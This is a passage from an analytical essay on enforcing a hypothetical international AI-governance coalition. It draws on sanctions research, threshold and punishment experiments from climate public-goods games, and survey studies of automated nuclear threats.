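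Even so, the difference between these rates matters for deterrence. By the condition given earlier, a 75 per cent chance of response deters a breach worth up to three times the penalty, while a 22 per cent chance deters only a breach worth up to little more than a quarter of the penalty. Economic promises may be easier to keep than military ones because nobody has to die for them, but they may also be easier to break because a government can grant a few export licences without anyone calling it a betrayal.

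Drezner studied that kind of slippage in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). He tried to explain the puzzle that sanctions with more international cooperation had often been less successful. He argued that governments could usually agree on joint sanctions but then backslid, under pressure from their own exporters or in response to offers from the target. Coalitions were more likely to stay together when an international organisation supported the sanctions, while ad hoc coalitions tended to break up.

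This finding favours the EU over most other groups of states. Trade policy belongs to the EU as a whole, so once the Commission has raised a tariff, no member may keep charging the old one. Even a government that refused to support countermeasures can't legally opt out once they are adopted. An AI coalition would include countries such as India, Japan and Canada, each with its own customs service and export licences. Unless they gave a common body similar authority over the agreed penalties, each could vote for a response and then quietly let its own companies keep trading.

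## Experiments on thresholds and punishment

Sanctions coalitions and alliances differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which rule made their members keep or break a promise. Experimenters can change one rule at a time. In some games, a group loses money unless its members together contribute enough to prevent the loss. In others, members can pay to punish those who don't contribute. Survey experiments test whether people find a threat more believable when a machine would carry it out.

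### Groups facing a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the basic game. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which has to reach €120, or €20 per player. If it does, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

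At 90 per cent, cooperating clearly pays better. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €4 on average. Yet when *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the experiment, only about half the groups reached €120. At 10 per cent, a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average even if the group fails, so a group that fails is not making a mistake. A coalition whose members think a catastrophe is unlikely may be in the same position.

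Everyone in that game knows how much the group has to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure how much they needed to pay to prevent the loss, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Players announced a non-binding plan for how many chips to buy, then made their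 actual choice once.

The required number of chips averaged 150 in every version, but how precisely players knew it varied between versions. The second column below, derived from the payoffs, shows what one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer when the others were doing their share.

| Chips required | Value of one more chip | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
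| 150 | €15.05 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

When players know that the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, one more chip raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so no player has a selfish reason to buy more. But the ten members together gain €2 from each extra chip, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more.

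If R is the width of the range, an extra chip is worth its price when

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means when R is at most about 15.8. Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the model predicted. Players still bought some chips when the range was wide, mostly the cheap ones, but ten cheap chips each only brought the group to 100.

The same payoffs explain why uncertainty about the loss matters so little. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, each contribution is still decisive, and the last chip still saves its buyer at least €10 for €1. Uncertainty about the required number of chips, by contrast, makes each contribution only slightly likely to be decisive.

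### When better information arrives late

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and they may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Participants played a version of Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six. Each started with $40 and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the group paid too little. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received more precise information.

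| What players knew about the required total | Average paid by the group | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where it cut the chance of success from 85 per cent to almost zero. The most precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have improved the chance of success, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference between 42 and 61 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe, though the others fell short by an average of a few dollars per player.

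Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment in which groups had to reach an intermediate total by the middle of the game. Contributions rose before that point, and groups were modestly more likely to reach the final total. This is some support for setting successive thresholds, as the middle-power agreement does.

An AI coalition can't be sure how much pressure its target can withstand, so each signatory can tell itself that its own embargo will hardly change the outcome. Nor can anybody locate the point at which AI research becomes dangerous as precisely as the successful groups could locate their thresholds. A treaty can set an exact limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but governments still won't know where the danger begins, and one may believe that it can safely go somewhat further.

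Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries have to create a penalty themselves. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade in controlled substances with countries outside the agreement. An exact limit then helps because governments know when the penalty will follow, even if they don't know when disaster will strike, but someone still has to impose the penalty.

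### Leaving punishment to others

Experimenters usually study punishment in a public-goods game. Each player decides whether to pay into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the money and divides it equally among all the players. With five players and a multiplier of 3.1, a payment of €0.50 returns €0.31 to each player, so the contributor loses €0.19. Free riders, who take their share without contributing, therefore earn more than contributors, and cooperation typically breaks down.

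Cooperation often recovers if members can pay to fine each other. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* summarises experiments by Fehr and Gächter and by Fudenberg and Pathak, in which people frequently punished free riders at their own expense. They did so even when they joined a new group each round and so had little to gain if the offender behaved better later. When a group plays for long enough, members usually cooperate because they expect to be fined otherwise, and they rarely have to impose a fine.

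The alternative is to stop cooperating. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that this prevents exploitation but also means the cooperators lose everything they gained by working together. Britain, France and Germany had a similar problem with Iran, because the penalty available to them would also end the agreement.

A member who contributes but leaves others to impose the fines benefits from the same cooperation without the burden of punishing. Economists call such a member a second-order free rider. In a sanctions coalition, an example is a signatory that supports the penalty but keeps trading. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* lists possible retaliation among the drawbacks of punishing, and a signatory facing a superpower has particular reason to fear it.

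The temptation to leave punishment to others is especially clear when one punisher is enough. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* uses a game in which one member of a group of four can steal half of what the other three have. Any of the three can pay to restore everyone's money, and all of them benefit if just one does. In the last 15 of the 30 rounds, paying also penalized the thief. The experiment found that people can coordinate such punishment without talking to each other, but each victim would still prefer somebody else to pay. Rivals that could each sabotage the same AI project have the same problem.

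### Paying for punishment in advance

Groups can also fund punishment before anyone has misbehaved, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared the two methods using 100 people in groups of five. Each player began the 25-round main game with €24. In every round, they could contribute €0.50 to the pot, contribute nothing, or sit out for a guaranteed €0.40.

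With individual punishment, a member saw who had contributed and could then pay €0.50 to fine each free rider €1. With pooled punishment, members decided before seeing the contributions whether to pay a €0.50 tax. Each free rider then lost €1 for every member who paid it. In the last 15 rounds, these fines also applied to members who contributed to the pot but did not help to punish.

Few people paid the tax until the fines also covered those who didn't pay it. After that change, groups with only pooled punishment contributed more. In groups with both pooled and individual punishment, most members paid the tax in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. Members had a financial reason to pay, because if four paid the tax, the fifth would save €0.50 by refusing but lose €4.

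This stability was expensive. If everyone contributes and nobody spends anything on punishment, each member gains €1.05 a round. The tax that funds pooled punishment reduces that to €0.55, and groups that could use only pooled punishment averaged about €0.51 once people who didn't pay the tax were also fined. Most of the loss was therefore the tax itself, which paid for punishment that was rarely needed. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made pooled punishment expensive to match the mathematical model they were testing, and they note that more efficient systems are possible.

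*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested another arrangement, in which members fund a leader who can punish any of them. A coalition might similarly pay a common body to administer its penalties. In either case, paying has to be compulsory, which supports the earlier argument for penalising members that refuse to compensate a victim of retaliation, or for collecting their money when they join.

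### Requiring a minimum number of punishers

A coalition can also agree that nobody has to punish until enough members are ready. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles examined this idea in 2010 with a mathematical model, not an experiment. In their model, members signal that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others have signalled too. Each member also loses less by punishing when more take part. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* notes that many other models assume each individual punishes automatically and alone.

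Five signatories might agree on a penalty that works only if at least three impose it. Each gains 10 units if the penalty works and loses 4 by taking part. A member that knows exactly two others will act gains a net 6 units by joining them. A member that expects nobody else to act stays out, because punishing alone would achieve nothing. A known minimum can therefore make participation worthwhile, but members still need some way to assure each other that they will reach it. The middle-power agreement's 20 per cent rule provides that assurance at the start, but it doesn't require a new count before each penalty.

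The closest laboratory evidence is Barrett and Dannenberg's game in which groups had to contribute a known total of 150 chips, because a minimum number of punishers is also a known total that a group must reach. Eight of ten groups reached the 150 chips. However, the players were preventing a loss to themselves, not punishing someone who could retaliate.

Models should be kept separate from experimental evidence because they don't always predict what people do. The model that Traulsen and colleagues tested correctly predicted that pooled punishment needs fines for those who don't support it. It also predicted that individual punishment would become the usual strategy when it was the only kind available, but most members used it in only 27 per cent of the last ten rounds. With almost no free riders left, they had little reason to punish.

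In another model, from *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), pooled punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, but a fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for punishment, can help to establish it. The rewards are needed only at first. The founders of an AI coalition could similarly offer early members better access to each other's markets, although a few dozen governments would be a much smaller population than the one in the model.

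### Threats carried out by machines

A machine that imposes the penalty would seem to solve the problem of reluctant members. The Soviet Union came close to building one for nuclear retaliation. If its Dead Hand system detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker, who still made the final decision.

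In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether full automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe. In one version of the threat Putin kept control, and in the other a computer would launch the weapon automatically.

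The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions. The table compares automation with human control in the first and last surveys.

| Measure | First public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch if NATO defied the threat | 12 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
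| Willingness to defy the threat | Strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 percentage points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 percentage points higher | No significant difference |

The second public survey used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

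The politicians' answers are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to defy the threat even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. The politicians are closer to real decision-makers than the public samples are, and their answers give little support to the idea that automation makes threats more believable.

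Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought a launch likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The politicians' average estimate rose by about four percentage points. A coalition can get this benefit by publishing the response matched to each threshold, without automating anything. But explicit threats also made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to increase military spending, so a target might respond to a published list of penalties by preparing for them.

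Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and they worry that their results could tempt governments to build them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. A fully automated system would have no person to make that judgment, and even a human supervisor might trust the machine too much to overrule it. Hackers could also set off the system, and it could act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Automatic sanctions would be far less deadly, but a rival that tampered with inspection data might still cause the coalition to sanction an innocent state.

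### How far the results apply to governments

The sums in these games are small. Participants in the Australian experiment earned about $20 on average, including a $10 attendance fee, and students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could lose €15. Larger stakes don't change the basic calculation, because a government also has less reason to contribute when its contribution is unlikely to affect the outcome. That finding plausibly applies to states, as does the finding that people break more of their pledges when they don't know how much is enough. The exact success rates and the point at which cooperation collapses depend on the payoffs, so they shouldn't be applied to a treaty.

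Players also knew more than governments would. Even when the threshold was uncertain, they knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier studies of uncertain thresholds gave players the probabilities. It also cites evidence that people who are unsure how large a shared resource is tend to overestimate it and take too much. Governments have no agreed probabilities for the dangers of AI, and those that want to continue their research may be similarly optimistic.

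In Hurlstone's game, players could see everyone's contributions after each round, and nobody could secretly take back a payment. A government, however, can hide AI research or quietly let its companies evade an embargo. Traulsen and colleagues note that individual punishment works only when members have enough information about each other. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a coalition should respond to a suspected breach it can't confirm.

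Most of the games also give every player the same money and the same choices. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players received between €20 and €60 and shared the effort unfairly. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment in which the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Those who had paid nothing, and so were richer, continued to pay much less afterwards unless the group could exchange pledges. A coalition that starts by letting some members do less may likewise find it hard to get them to do more later.

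Governments also act on behalf of other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had elected representatives play for their groups and found that people chose those who pressured the other side into cooperating. A minister might therefore bargain harder than a student playing for herself. Anger makes individuals punish a free rider at their own expense, but it is a less reliable motive for a cabinet, which has to answer to exporters as well as voters.

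The punishment results apply least well to a superpower. In the laboratory, offenders are no stronger than the other players, and software collects the fines, but no coalition can deduct money from the United States or China. The ratio of the offender's loss to the punisher's cost may be realistic. Traulsen's players spent €0.50 to take €1 from an offender, and by the U.S. International Trade Commission's estimates, the full Glenn sanctions would have cost India and Pakistan about $2.30 for every dollar they cost the United States. But those sanctions would have done very little harm to India's economy, whereas a single fine in the laboratory was twice what a free rider saved.

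The surveys on automation also assume that the target knows the launch system is switched on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this, but a real target would have to find it out for itself and decide whether someone might switch the system off again. Automation is also better suited to a missile than to an embargo. A computer could start sanctions, but governments would have to keep enforcing them for months or years and could change their minds at any time.
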